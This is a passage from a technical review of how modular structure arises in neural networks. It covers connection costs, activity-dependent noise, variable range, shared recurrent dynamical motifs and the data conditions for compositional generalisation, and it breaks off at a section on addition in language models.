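The network with *x* and *y* is a toy, but Saha and colleagues found something similar in their networks trained on cognitive tasks. They tried to separate two tasks, one that requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and one that requires reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They compared networks whose units use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that never goes negative, with networks whose units use tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1.

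In the softplus network, 74 per cent of the units specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh network. The index of separation combines how much each removal harms the intended task with how much it harms the other. Measured on single units, the index was 0.59 for the softplus network and zero for the tanh network described earlier, until the researchers rotated the tanh network's activation space. Searching for a better assignment of whole units to the tasks raised the tanh network's index only to 0.08, while a linear transformation more flexible than a rotation raised it to 0.47.

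Since both networks learned the same tasks, the activation function largely determined whether modules lined up with units. The search for subspaces uses the task labels, so it could in principle find a separation that the network doesn't use. Saha and colleagues guarded against this by testing the ablations on held-out data. They also separated content from style in image models and grammar from meaning in language models. The evidence there is weaker because it rests mostly on which images or sentences lay closest together in each subspace, rather than on whether an ablation hurt performance on a task.

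In an earlier study, *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for modules among the weights of image networks trained to pick the odd one out of four pictures. In the other three, one shape lay inside another and touched it. The rule had two parts, "inside" and "contact", but the networks trained only on the combination. The researchers froze the trained weights, searched for a small subset that could judge "inside" while ignoring "contact", and removed it from the full network. If the network had stored a template for the combination, the removal should have harmed both judgements equally.

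Lepori and colleagues tested three image architectures and a small language model, which had to detect errors of grammatical agreement. They searched each trained model for a subset of weights that performs one part of the task, then ablated that subset. In many of the models, the ablation harmed one part of the task more than the other. Few of the models divided perfectly, and the language model divided more consistently after general pretraining. The search trains directly on the part in question, so it might assemble a new computation from spare weights. The ablation is better evidence, because removing newly assembled parts should not selectively damage the original network. The image networks were trained without weight decay, so a network can divide to some extent without pressure to keep its weights small.

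### Goals that change while their parts stay the same

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon proposed that modules evolve when goals keep changing but the subgoals stay fixed. They simulated evolution in a population of small networks. Random mutations altered the connections, and the better networks left more copies.

The networks received input from a "retina" of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects. One goal was to answer yes if both sides had an object, and the other was to answer yes if either side did. The experimenters kept switching between the two goals. Detecting objects on each side was useful for both goals, and only the last step changed between "and" and "or".

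The networks became tangled when the goal was fixed, but when goals alternated, they developed one module for each side and a small final part that combined the two answers. After each switch, evolution had to change only that final part. Kashtan and Alon suggest that the repeated changes guide the population to a region where good solutions to the different goals lie close together and networks tend to be modular. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) presents a model simple enough to solve exactly, which also offers a possible explanation for why changing goals can speed up evolution.

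The review *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) reports that goals that varied at random did not produce modules, and that modularity declines when the goals stop varying. So on this account, the environment has to keep changing, and each new goal has to share parts with the last.

Modular changes are harder to define in general. Under one proposed definition, a change from one goal to another is modular if some network does well on the first, another does well on the second, and the two have identical weights outside a single module. The retina example fits this definition because only the "and" or "or" part differs. But almost any change of goal would also fit if the networks were large enough. If a large network needs only a tenth of its weights to perform either task, we could call that tenth a module and replace it entirely, leaving the unused weights the same.

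The effect has also proved fragile. In an informal attempt to repeat the retina experiment with a simpler rule for choosing which networks reproduced, the networks came out non-modular under both fixed and alternating goals. One possible reason is that switching repeatedly between the same two goals can favour a non-modular network tuned to that particular switch. A better test might use many goals that share subgoals and never repeat a goal.

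*Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports another negative result, from simulated gene networks whose targets alternated. Modularity didn't increase under any combination of parameters, or in a version where only half of the target genes took part in the contest that drove the changes.

The kind of mutation may explain part of the disagreement. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) compared mutations that add a random number to a connection with mutations that multiply it by a random number. When particular inputs mattered only for particular outputs, modules evolved under multiplication but not under addition. Multiplying a connection close to zero leaves it close to zero, so unnecessary connections shrink and stay small, whereas adding random numbers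 keeps them drifting.

All these experiments used mutation and selection, so they don't show whether alternating goals would divide a network trained by gradient descent. There is some reason to expect that they would, because if a new goal requires changes to only a tenth of the weights, either method has far fewer dimensions to search. But gradient descent also changes weights by addition, though in amounts determined by the loss, and this might make division less likely.

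### A cost on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, obtained modules using the same kind of retina while keeping the "and" goal throughout. One set of populations evolved for performance alone. In the other, selection also favoured networks with a smaller sum of squared connection lengths. Performance mattered more, because this sum affected selection only 25 per cent of the time.

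They ran 50 trials of each kind for 25,000 generations. The table gives the results.

| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of trials | 56% of trials |
| Units that answer the left and right subproblems perfectly | 0% of trials | 39% of trials |
| Median share of correct answers | 0.98 | 1.00 |

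Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at every combination of connection cost and modularity to see why selection for performance alone did not produce modules. They found networks that performed perfectly throughout this space, both modular and non-modular, so selection for performance did not favor either kind. The perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular, so adding selection for low cost moved the populations towards modularity.

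The resulting modules helped networks adapt when the goal changed. After a switch from "and" to "or", networks that had evolved with the connection cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for those that had evolved without it. After the opposite switch, the medians were 12 and 222.5. Combining the cost with alternating goals raised modularity further, so the two explanations are compatible. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that a connection cost also leads to hierarchy, in which modules contain smaller modules. Without the cost, networks did not become hierarchical even when the task was hierarchical.

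When Clune and colleagues scrambled the positions of the inputs in the retina task, Q was still 0.35, and they got similar results when they counted connections instead of measuring their length. These tests address one possible objection to the retina result, which is that short connections would naturally keep the two sides apart because the left and right pixels were physically separate and longer connections were penalized more.

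A more serious objection is that a high Q can be partly a by-product of sparse wiring. The connection cost also raised Q on a task with no separable parts, deciding whether any four of the eight pixels were on, though less than on the retina task. Low cost and high Q were linked even in random networks that performed no task. Better evidence for functional modules is that the networks separate left from right inputs and contain units that solve the two subproblems.

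Penalizing connections can also divide reinforcement-learning agents' networks into modules. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), agents trained on navigation tasks developed separate modules for movement along the *x* and *y* axes as the penalty increased. When the penalty rose beyond the point of full separation, the networks relied increasingly on information about the goal, until they used nothing else. Past a certain threshold, both the sparse wiring and the agents' reward collapsed.

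### Why small weights are not enough

Weight decay, which played a large part in producing the rotation algorithm in modular addition, has a different effect from a connection cost. Suppose a signal can travel over one connection of strength 1 or two of strength 0.71 each. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which is about 1 in both cases. A connection cost penalises the number of connections, which is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. Weight decay therefore keeps weights small without favouring fewer connections, so a network can mix its signals without increasing the penalty.

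*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* describes experiments that bear this out. The network had three hidden layers of 32 units and had to learn four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output:

y = [f₁(x₁), f₂(x₂), f₃(x₃), f₄(x₄)]

A fully modular network would have four separate channels. During training, the researchers added random noise to the activity *h* of every hidden unit, with variance proportional to |h|^α. With α = 0, the variance is the same for every unit. With α = 1, it grows in proportion to activity, roughly as it does in biological neurons, and with α = 2, it grows with the square of activity.

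The network divided into four channels with α = 1 and α = 2, but not without noise or with α = 0. For a single hidden layer, we can see why from the average loss that the noise adds:

ΔL = σ² Σ W² |h|^α

Here *W* is a weight leaving a hidden unit, *h* is that unit's activity and σ is the strength of the noise. With α = 0, the activity drops out, leaving the sum of squared weights, which is weight decay. With a larger α, the penalty on a connection depends on how active the unit behind it is. Very active units that feed several outputs then incur a large penalty, which the network can reduce by using separate units for each output. The researchers could add this term directly to the loss instead of using noise.

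More noise made the modules clearer but the network's answers less accurate. A purely linear network, trained to copy its four inputs, did not divide into modules even with α = 2. ReLU units encouraged modules more than tanh units did, which agrees with the difference between the softplus and tanh networks of Saha and colleagues.

The method also needs a lot of data, because the number of examples required grows exponentially with the number of separate variables. If ten values per variable were enough, four variables would need 10,000 combinations and eight would need 100 million. A network seems to need plentiful data to discover modules this way, even though it can benefit from them when data are scarce.

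In biology, noise has a longer history as an explanation for modules. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) lists simulations in which modules arose because the translation from genes to a network was noisy, and others in which modules reduced interference between patterns of activity.

### The range of the variables

Penalties and noise favor separating a network's signals, but whether separation helps also depends on the data. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) proved that the deciding property is whether two variables can take their extreme values together, not whether they are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other.

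The theorem concerns a linear network that encodes several variables s₁, s₂ and so on in its units and recovers them exactly. A unit's activity, like a neuron's firing rate, cannot be negative. Of the networks that meet these conditions, the theorem describes the one that uses the least energy, measured by squared activity and squared weights. The question is whether each of its units carries only one variable.

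We can compare one unit that carries s₁ + s₂ with two units that carry one variable each. Every unit needs a constant, its bias, that is just large enough to keep its activity from going below zero. If the variables are uncorrelated and average zero, the rest of the activity costs the same in both designs. The mixed unit is then cheaper when

b² < b₁² + b₂²

where *b* is its bias and b₁ and b₂ are the biases of the two separate units.

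If both variables range from −1 to 1, the separate units each need a bias of 1, for a total of 2. The bias the mixed unit needs depends on which pairs of values occur.

| Pairs of values fill | Lowest value of s₁ + s₂ | Cost of mixed unit | Cost of separate units | Cheaper design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A square | −2 | 4 | 2 | Separate |
| A circle of radius 1 | −1.41 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| A diamond with its points on the axes | −1 | 1 | 2 | Mixed |

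In the square, both variables can be −1 at once, so the mixed unit needs a bias of 2. In the diamond, one variable is always 0 when the other is at an extreme, so a bias of 1 is enough. In all three cases, each variable has the same range and the two are uncorrelated.

The full theorem covers any number of variables, including correlated ones. With the average of each variable set to zero, the best network separates them if and only if

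(min w·s)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

for every set of weights *w* that mixes variables. The angle brackets mean an average over the data. (The formula assumes that each variable's sign is chosen so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum.) For two uncorrelated variables that range from −1 to 1, the condition has a simple geometric meaning: if we stretch a rubber band around the data points, it has to enclose the circle of radius 1.

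Data that include all four corners of the range always satisfy the condition. Suppose two variables take only the values −1 and 1, and agree 80 per cent of the time. Their correlation is 0.6, so they are far from independent, but all four corners occur and the most efficient network still separates them. But removing a single critical point can make mixing the variables more efficient than separating them, as Dorrell and colleagues showed with a data set built for the purpose.

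The pattern also held in non-linear networks. In one task, the input was an image with a single lit pixel, and the network had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine positions it had within that region. When regions and positions were mixed uniformly, the hidden units separated the two variables, but only under the energy and non-negativity constraints. The units mixed the variables more as more corner combinations were left out of the data, but not when the diagonal was removed. Correlations that kept the corners also caused less mixing than removing corners did, even when the variables were equally dependent in both cases. A non-linear autoencoder and a network trained on realistic images showed the same pattern.

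The theorem describes the optimal solution, which training may not find. It also concerns single units, so a network whose units mix variables may still keep those variables in separate subspaces, as in the example with *x* and *y*. And a network can separate the variables without being able to recombine them, as the spot-drawing networks showed.

### Depth and the choice of connections

Even a network with few connections may have the wrong ones. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that each draw one picture by turning a pixel's coordinates into its colour. People had bred such networks on Picbreeder, a system for evolving images, by repeatedly choosing the pictures they liked. The networks that drew a skull, a butterfly and an apple had sparse connections and recognisable parts. Gradient descent can train networks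 to reproduce the same pictures, but their features are usually tangled and overlapping.

Do and colleagues kept the wiring of an evolved network, reset its weights and trained it again. Some of the orderly features returned, including symmetrical ones. The team then started from fully connected networks and, whenever two units in the same layer responded almost identically, removed one of them. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left it with clearer features. Three standard pruning methods that kept the same number of weights did not make the features clearer, so the choice of connections mattered more than their number.

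The researchers also varied depth, adding or removing up to three layers from a reference depth. For each picture, their score peaked at one depth and fell quickly on either side. More complex pictures tended to need deeper networks, but the relation was noisy.

The score is only indirect evidence that a network has separate parts. To calculate it, the researchers changed one weight at a time and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score is the share of weights for which it did, so it measures whether the picture survives small changes, and a weight that does almost nothing also raises it. The test does distinguish between networks, since the three standard pruning methods scored 0 on all three pictures. But the evidence for a narrow range of depths comes from a small set of pictures and one simple architecture.

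Dividing the architecture into blocks doesn't guarantee useful modules either. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux, 2026) makes this point and proposes that groups of neurons compete during training, so that the network learns which group handles which input. The competition encourages the groups to specialise without fixing in advance what each one does.

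### Which causes lie in the environment

Two of the causes of modularity lie in the environment: goals that change while sharing subgoals, and variables whose extreme values occur together. The others belong to the network or its training, and researchers can alter them while the task stays the same. They are connection costs, noise that grows with activity, limits on energy or resources, the activation function, depth, and the way mutations change connections.

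Most of the successful experiments combined a separable task with a cost, noise or another constraint on the network. The retina task has a left and a right half, but with a fixed goal, the networks split into those halves only when connections had a cost. Networks needed activity-dependent noise to separate the four unrelated functions, and energy and non-negativity constraints to separate the nine regions and positions. A cost without a separable task still raised Q, but the resulting groups had no subproblems to solve. The environment therefore seems to determine which divisions would be useful, while costs and architecture largely determine whether the network adopts one and whether that division appears in single units.

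Alternating goals are the main candidate for an environment that produces modules unaided, but the evidence for them is also the most mixed. The study by Lepori and colleagues suggests that large networks can partly divide into modules without weight decay or an explicit penalty on connections, but it doesn't identify the cause. By the earlier standard of spontaneity, the cleanest modules had help from a penalty or from noise, though neither specified what the modules should be.

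## When one learned part is used for several tasks

Modules help a network mainly when each one serves several tasks. Suppose every task requires the network to attend to one of ten signals, transform it in one of ten ways and give one of ten kinds of response. With one module for each option, the network can combine 30 modules to perform 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 tasks.

Reuse needs far fewer parts, but an ordinary loss doesn't depend on the number of parts. A network with 1,000 separate solutions can fit the training data as well as a network with 30 shared parts. A network trained on only 300 of the tasks needs only 300 separate solutions, because the other 700 tasks don't affect the loss. Training therefore favours reuse only if something puts separate solutions at a disadvantage. The network may have too few weights to hold them, a penalty may increase the loss when it uses extra weights,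 or it may see too few examples of each task. Reuse helps when examples are scarce because each option occurs in 100 of the 1,000 tasks, and a shared part can learn from all 100.

### Shared motifs in recurrent networks

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained single recurrent networks on 15 simple tasks that neuroscientists use to study memory and decisions in people and animals. In MemoryPro, the network sees a direction on a circle, holds it in memory after it disappears, and then responds in the same direction. In MemoryAnti, it responds in the opposite direction. DelayPro and DelayAnti require the same two responses, but the stimulus stays on until the end. *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* describes a version of these tasks in which the stimulus also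 stays on. A rule input, with one unit for each task, indicates which task to perform.

The state of a recurrent network, meaning the activations of all its units at one moment, can keep changing while the input stays constant. A fixed point is a state at which it stops changing. Even a network with a single unit can compute with fixed points. Suppose the unit updates its activation *h* by the rule

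h ← tanh(2h)

This rule has fixed points at 0 and at about 0.96 and −0.96. Starting from 0.1, the unit moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and on up to 0.96. Starting from −0.1, it ends at −0.96. The two outer points are stable, so the unit can use them to store a yes or a no after the input is gone. The point at 0 is unstable and acts as a decision boundary, because a slight push to either side sends the unit to the outer point on that side.

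A direction can be any angle, so two stable points can't store it. The networks instead used a ring attractor, a closed loop of fixed points on which each position stands for one angle. The network's state settles at the position for the stimulus and stays there. The ring attractor is an example of what Driscoll and colleagues call a dynamical motif, a recurring pattern of activity that is organised around fixed points and carries out a particular computation.

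Even a network trained only on MemoryPro used one motif, a ring, for both memory and response. During the memory period, the ring lay in directions of activation space that the output weights did not read, so the network stored the angle without responding. When the signal to wait turned off, the ring rotated into directions that the output weights could read.

To find out whether two tasks share a motif, Driscoll and colleagues blended their inputs:

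u = (1 − α)u_A + αu_B

They raised α from 0 to 1 in small steps and located the fixed points at each step. If a fixed point moved smoothly from its place in task A to its place in task B, without vanishing or changing from stable to unstable, they concluded that both tasks used the same motif. MemoryPro and MemoryAnti shared a ring by this test. Two categorisation tasks shared a decision boundary, even though one required a response when two stimuli fell in the same category and the other when they fell in different categories. The test found no such connection between DelayAnti and ReactPro, in which the network responds at once. It is better at finding shared motifs than at ruling them out, because a different path between the two inputs might have revealed a connection.

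The networks also depended on the motifs. Driscoll and colleagues grouped units by the parts of the tasks in which their activity varied most, then silenced selected groups. Silencing one group harmed only the tasks with a delayed response. After this, the ring no longer rotated to where the output weights could read it, but earlier stimulus processing hardly changed. Silencing another group harmed tasks that required a response in the opposite direction and had little effect on their "pro" counterparts. The boundaries between groups were partly arbitrary, and in two of the six examples the researchers silenced two neighbouring groups together.

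The best evidence for reuse comes from teaching trained networks a new task. The researchers trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, froze all the weights and added a new rule input. They then trained only the 256 weights from this input, leaving the 65,536 recurrent weights fixed. The networks still learned MemoryAnti. Pretraining on just two tasks, DelayAnti and MemoryPro, worked about as well as pretraining on all 14, presumably because networks learn the reversal from DelayAnti and the memory from MemoryPro. Networks pretrained only on "pro" tasks learned MemoryAnti slowly and less reliably. They had to form a new motif for the reversal, but still reused the old one for memory.

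This is strong evidence for the reuse claim and some evidence for the recombination claim, although the network had to be trained on the new task to find the right rule input. Driscoll and colleagues cite earlier work in which a weighted sum of familiar rule inputs let a network perform a new task without training. Reuse has limits even within this set, since a few tasks needed motifs that no other task used, and most of those tasks were harder to learn through the rule input alone.

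Researchers can also teach a network the parts in advance. In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (2022), Ito and colleagues first trained networks on the elements of a set of tasks, which they called primitives pretraining. The networks then generalised well to new combinations. Because the researchers chose the elements, this shows that suitable parts help, but not that networks find them on their own. The networks of Driscoll and colleagues, by contrast, had to extract their motifs from whole tasks.

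Driscoll and colleagues also found the shared motifs in networks that were nearly ten times larger and had no noise, so a shortage of units is unlikely to explain them. They attribute the motifs mainly to the structure of the tasks and suggest that gradient descent may contribute. No term in the loss explicitly rewarded modules, but most of the networks had penalties on activity and weights, and units whose activity could not go negative. Dorrell and colleagues found that units separate variables under these conditions. Networks with tanh units had similar groupings, but these did not align with single units.

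### Networks that learn the same function twice

The double-addition networks of Csordás and colleagues, by contrast, learned addition separately for each pair of numbers. To find which weights each sum used, the researchers froze the trained network and gave every weight an on-off switch. They then trained the switches on one sum, with a penalty that encouraged them to turn off, so the weights that stayed on were mostly those needed for that sum.

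A feedforward network can't send both pairs through one adder in the same pass, so Csordás and colleagues gave it one pair at a time and set the inputs for the other pair to zero. It still shared few weights between the two sums. They also tested an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, which can process the two pairs in turn. Removing the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum to 2 per cent and left the second at 100 per cent. When the researchers presented the pairs one after the other, so that the network gained nothing from computing both sums at once, the same removal left accuracy at 4 per cent on the first sum and 96 per cent on the second.

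The same networks were better at separating different functions. In another test, they had to add or multiply two numbers, depending on an instruction, using the same input and output units for both operations. The two operations shared more weights near the inputs and outputs than in between. When the researchers kept only the weights for one operation and gave the instruction for the other, the feedforward network tended to perform the operation it still had. The LSTM tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

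Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where data enter and leave the network than on whether the operations are alike. To share an adder between two additions, a network must carry both pairs of numbers to it and send the two answers to different outputs. The researchers suggest that this routing is hard to learn because the same weights must both move the data and transform them.

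This could explain much of the disagreement with Driscoll and colleagues, whose tasks all used the same output units and largely the same inputs. Their networks had two separate input channels for stimuli, and the results for these channels fit the explanation fairly well. Silencing one group of units harmed tasks that relied on the first channel, and silencing another harmed tasks that relied on the second. But tasks that integrated information from different channels shared one ring for memory, and their signals then had to reach the same outputs. The comparison is only suggestive, because one study looked for shared weights and the other for shared patterns of activity.

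A network could also share weights between tasks because it has run out of unused ones. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of image tasks, each with the pixels of handwritten digits scrambled in a different fixed way. The last layer had the lowest capacity and filled up first, so later tasks had to share its weights with earlier ones. Sharing caused by limited capacity doesn't show that the network learned a function common to the tasks.

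They also found a lack of reuse on SCAN, a language task in which a network turns written commands into actions. Networks developed weights for particular combinations of commands, even though those combinations followed the same rules as the rest. A network that had learned the rules would not need such weights. The same pattern appeared on a large set of mathematics problems.

Some networks may still find a compositional solution by luck. In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) trained many recurrent networks from different starting weights to apply several lookup tables in sequence. A small share found at least partly compositional solutions without any special architecture.

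### Which combinations reveal the parts

A network that trains on some combinations of parts has to work out what the parts are from their combined effects. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, worked out when the data make this possible. A "teacher" network contains *M* modules, each of them a table of weights Θₘ. For each task it mixes a few of these in proportions zₘ and uses the result to process an input *x*:

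W = Σₘ zₘΘₘ, output = a · ReLU(Wx)

A "student" with the same design learns only from the teacher's inputs and outputs. It has no information about which modules a task uses, so it has to estimate its own mixture for each task.

Schug and colleagues proved that a student that fits the training tasks perfectly will also solve every new mixture of modules under three main conditions. Training must include every module at least once. The training combinations must be connected, meaning that a chain of tasks links any task to any other, with each task sharing a module with the next. The student must not have more hidden units or modules than the teacher. The theorem also assumes that the inputs cover the whole input space and that the modules aren't degenerate.

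The paper's example has six modules. Training includes the pairs 1+2, 2+3, 4+5 and 5+6, and the test is 1+6. Both modules in the test pair appear in training, but the student can still fail because no training task combines one of modules 1 to 3 with one of modules 4 to 6. Adding the pair 3+4 connects the two groups, and the student can then solve 1+6 and every other mixture.

We can see the failure in a network that adds the outputs of its two hidden units. The numbers below are the weights into those units, and the input is 1.

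| | Module 1 | Module 6 | Modules 1 and 6 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's weights | (3, −1) | (−2, 4) | (1, 3) |
| Teacher's output | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Student's weights | (3, −1) | (4, −2) | (7, −3) |
| Student's output | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The student has stored module 6 with the two hidden units swapped. This makes no difference when module 6 is used alone. It also makes no difference in the pairs 4+5 and 5+6, as long as modules 4 and 5 are swapped too. The mistake appears only when module 6 is combined with a module from the other group. Training on 3+4 reveals the mistake, because the student can then fit the data only if all six modules use the hidden units in the same order.

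A network can learn every part correctly in its own setting and still be unable to combine them, because the parts use incompatible internal codes. For the same reason, learners trained on every module, but with exactly one module per task, failed on new combinations.

Few combinations are required. Six modules form 15 pairs, and five of those pairs are enough. The theorem requires three tasks from each of the five, mixed in different proportions, for 15 training tasks in all. In general, the number of tasks required grows linearly with the number of modules, while the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

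The same count applies to the 1,000 tasks with 30 parts. Ten tasks can include every part if the first uses the first option at every stage, the second uses the second option, and so on, but then no two tasks share a part. Connecting all 30 parts takes at least 15 tasks, because the first task brings in three parts and each later task that shares a part with an earlier one adds at most two. A real network would probably need far more than this minimum, which satisfies only the conditions on coverage and connection.

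Excess capacity can hurt because a student with more modules than there are training tasks could fit every task perfectly by giving each its own module, without finding the parts. In experiments, Schug and colleagues found that a slightly oversized student learned better because training went more smoothly. But when tasks only switched modules on or off, the student's modules matched the teacher's less closely once the student had more than eight times as many hidden units or twice as many modules as the teacher. Adjusting weight decay did not fix this. When tasks combined modules in continuously varying proportions, extra capacity did no harm.

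The theorem guarantees only that a successful student's modules are linear combinations of the teacher's, so they may not match the teacher's modules one for one. For example, a student whose modules are Θ₁ + Θ₂ and Θ₁ − Θ₂ can reproduce the teacher's Θ₁ or Θ₂ by mixing them. Someone searching this network for Θ₁ would not find it as a separate module, even though the network can combine the parts perfectly.

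Schug and colleagues then tested several kinds of learner on limited data. The modular learners were hypernetworks, which generate the weights of another network, and they performed well on held-out combinations. Two standard methods without modules, ANIL and MAML, did not. ANIL shares its features across tasks and fits a new output layer for each, while MAML adapts its weights to each task from a common starting point. When a module was missing from training, the hypernetworks did worse than both, which suggests that their earlier success depended on the modules.

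The connection condition also mattered in a simple grid world in which an agent collects coloured objects. Each task combined up to three of eight hidden colour preferences, and the learner had to infer these preferences by watching an agent that behaved optimally. Predictions on new combinations were worse when the preferences were split into groups that never occurred together in training, even though the number of training combinations stayed about the same. The hypernetworks' accuracy also fell when a task combined more modules than any training task had.

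Building modules into an architecture doesn't ensure that training will find the right ones. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024), an ordinary modular network did worse than a network without modules at learning sums of sine waves. A modular network did better than both only when the researchers chose its starting weights with a method that pointed its modules towards the task's underlying parts.

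### The number of tasks and the size of the network

The theorem specifies which tasks a learner needs in ideal conditions, but real networks may keep separate solutions until the number of tasks becomes large. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), by Raventós and colleagues, found such a threshold. A transformer received pairs of inputs and outputs from a regression problem and had to predict the next output. The number of distinct problems in training varied, while the total number of training sequences stayed constant.

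When trained on up to about 64 problems, the transformer could not solve new ones. Its errors on the training problems closely matched those of the best possible learner that assumes every problem comes from the training set. With many more problems, it began to solve new ones. In small transformers, this change came at about 2^11.5 (2,900) problems, beyond which learning looked much as it did with an unlimited supply. Training four times as long produced similar learning curves.

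A perfect learner of the training problems would never have made this change, because it would assume that no new problems could appear. The transformer generalised by departing from the best solution for its training data, perhaps because keeping thousands of problems apart had become too difficult. But the part it reused was a general method for fitting data, not one of several parts that it could rearrange.

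In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) studied tasks that do have separate parts. They used a teacher much like the one described above, but the learners were multilayer perceptrons, plain feedforward networks without built-in modules. In one setting, each task combined up to three of 16 modules, each at one of six strengths, which makes 125,376 possible tasks. They trained the networks on some of the tasks and tested them on the rest.

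Networks trained on more tasks did better on held-out tasks, and the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. With enough data, larger networks also did better. This is surprising after the earlier result on excess capacity, since a larger network has more room to store separate solutions. It also differs from the finding that only modular learners generalised. This may be because the perceptrons received a description of each task as an input, whereas the earlier learners had to infer the task by adjusting their parameters. But the two studies differ in several ways, and neither isolates the cause.

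Redhardt and colleagues also showed that a compact solution exists. To approximate this kind of teacher with error at most ε, a perceptron needs a number of units that grows no faster than

1/√ε + M

Doubling the number of modules from 16 to 32 roughly doubles the resources they require, but the number of ways to choose three modules rises from 560 to 4,960. The proof builds a network that adds up the chosen modules, then multiplies the sum by the input. It computes products from squares, using xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4, and approximates each square with short line segments made from ReLU units. The theorem explains why storing a separate solution for each combination becomes less competitive as the number of modules grows, but it doesn't show that gradient descent will find the network built in the proof.

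The form in which a network was given its task mattered less than one might expect. The table shows results for four of the forms Redhardt and colleagues tested, as R² values, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Description of the task | Modules readable from the input | Modules readable from the third layer | Performance on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
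| List of modules and strengths | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Instruction in words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| List scrambled by another network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Worked examples only | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The middle columns come from linear probes. When the network was given only examples, a probe could not read the modules from the input but could read them from the third layer, so the network had extracted a description of the task from the examples. Some networks that were given the list of modules directly still failed to generalise, and in those the modules became harder to read in deeper layers. Across many networks, the modules were easier to read in those that generalised better.

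Success on held-out tasks is evidence for the recombination claim, since a network can't have stored a separate solution for a task it never saw. It is weaker evidence that the network contains one distinct part for each module. Redhardt and colleagues looked for the task description inside the network, but they didn't remove candidate parts to see which tasks the network would then perform worse on.

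Scale did not make up for poor coverage. The networks did worse when a module was missing from training and when the combinations were disconnected. They also did worse when a few modules were rare, though not when a few were much more common than the rest. Redhardt and colleagues explain that if a module occurs only a fixed number of times, a network can memorise those cases with a fixed amount of capacity. The first version of the paper was titled *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, and the "can" in the later title fits these results better.

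In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) reached a similar conclusion for images. They separately varied the amount of data, the number of concepts and the share of concept combinations seen in training. Generalisation to new combinations depended on the diversity of the data rather than on its amount alone. As coverage increased, the models came to represent an image as a sum of parts, such as one vector for its colour and another for its shape.

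If a representation adds up in this way, a few combinations determine all the others. For example,

red circle = blue circle + red square − blue square

Suppose a model represents each coloured shape as the sum of a colour part and a shape part. With ten colours and ten shapes, 19 of the 100 combinations are then enough to determine the other 81, provided that the 19 are connected in the sense of Schug and colleagues. This does not hold for a model without the additive structure. Uselis and colleagues found that the pretrained image models DINO and CLIP performed better than chance on unseen combinations but well short of perfectly, which suggests that their representations are only partly additive.

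Results from larger models are mixed too. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes Qiu and colleagues' study of semantic parsing, which turns sentences into formal expressions. When the researchers fine-tuned language models for the task, larger models did no better on new combinations and sometimes did worse. Performance did improve with size when the models learned from examples in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat the larger ones. Redhardt and colleagues cite several other studies in which a gap between familiar and new combinations persisted as models grew. In four image generators they tested, success at drawing several concepts together correlated with how well a probe could read those concepts from the model's activations.

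The controlled experiments suggest that missing or rare combinations could account for some of these failures. This is hard to check, because Redhardt and colleagues could measure coverage only by generating the tasks from a known list of modules, and nobody has such a list for photographs or ordinary text.

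## Algorithmic primitives in language models

Researchers looking for reusable operations in language models have no list of them to check against, so they have to start from the trained model. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns mainly by predicting the next token. Addition is a good first example because small networks trained on modular addition show what an algorithm for it can look like.

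In a transformer language model, each token has a vector that passes through the layers in order. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds something to it:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here aₗ is the output of attention and mₗ is the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Because layers pass on information by adding vectors, a researcher can add one too, and later layers will process it with the rest.

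### Two accounts of addition

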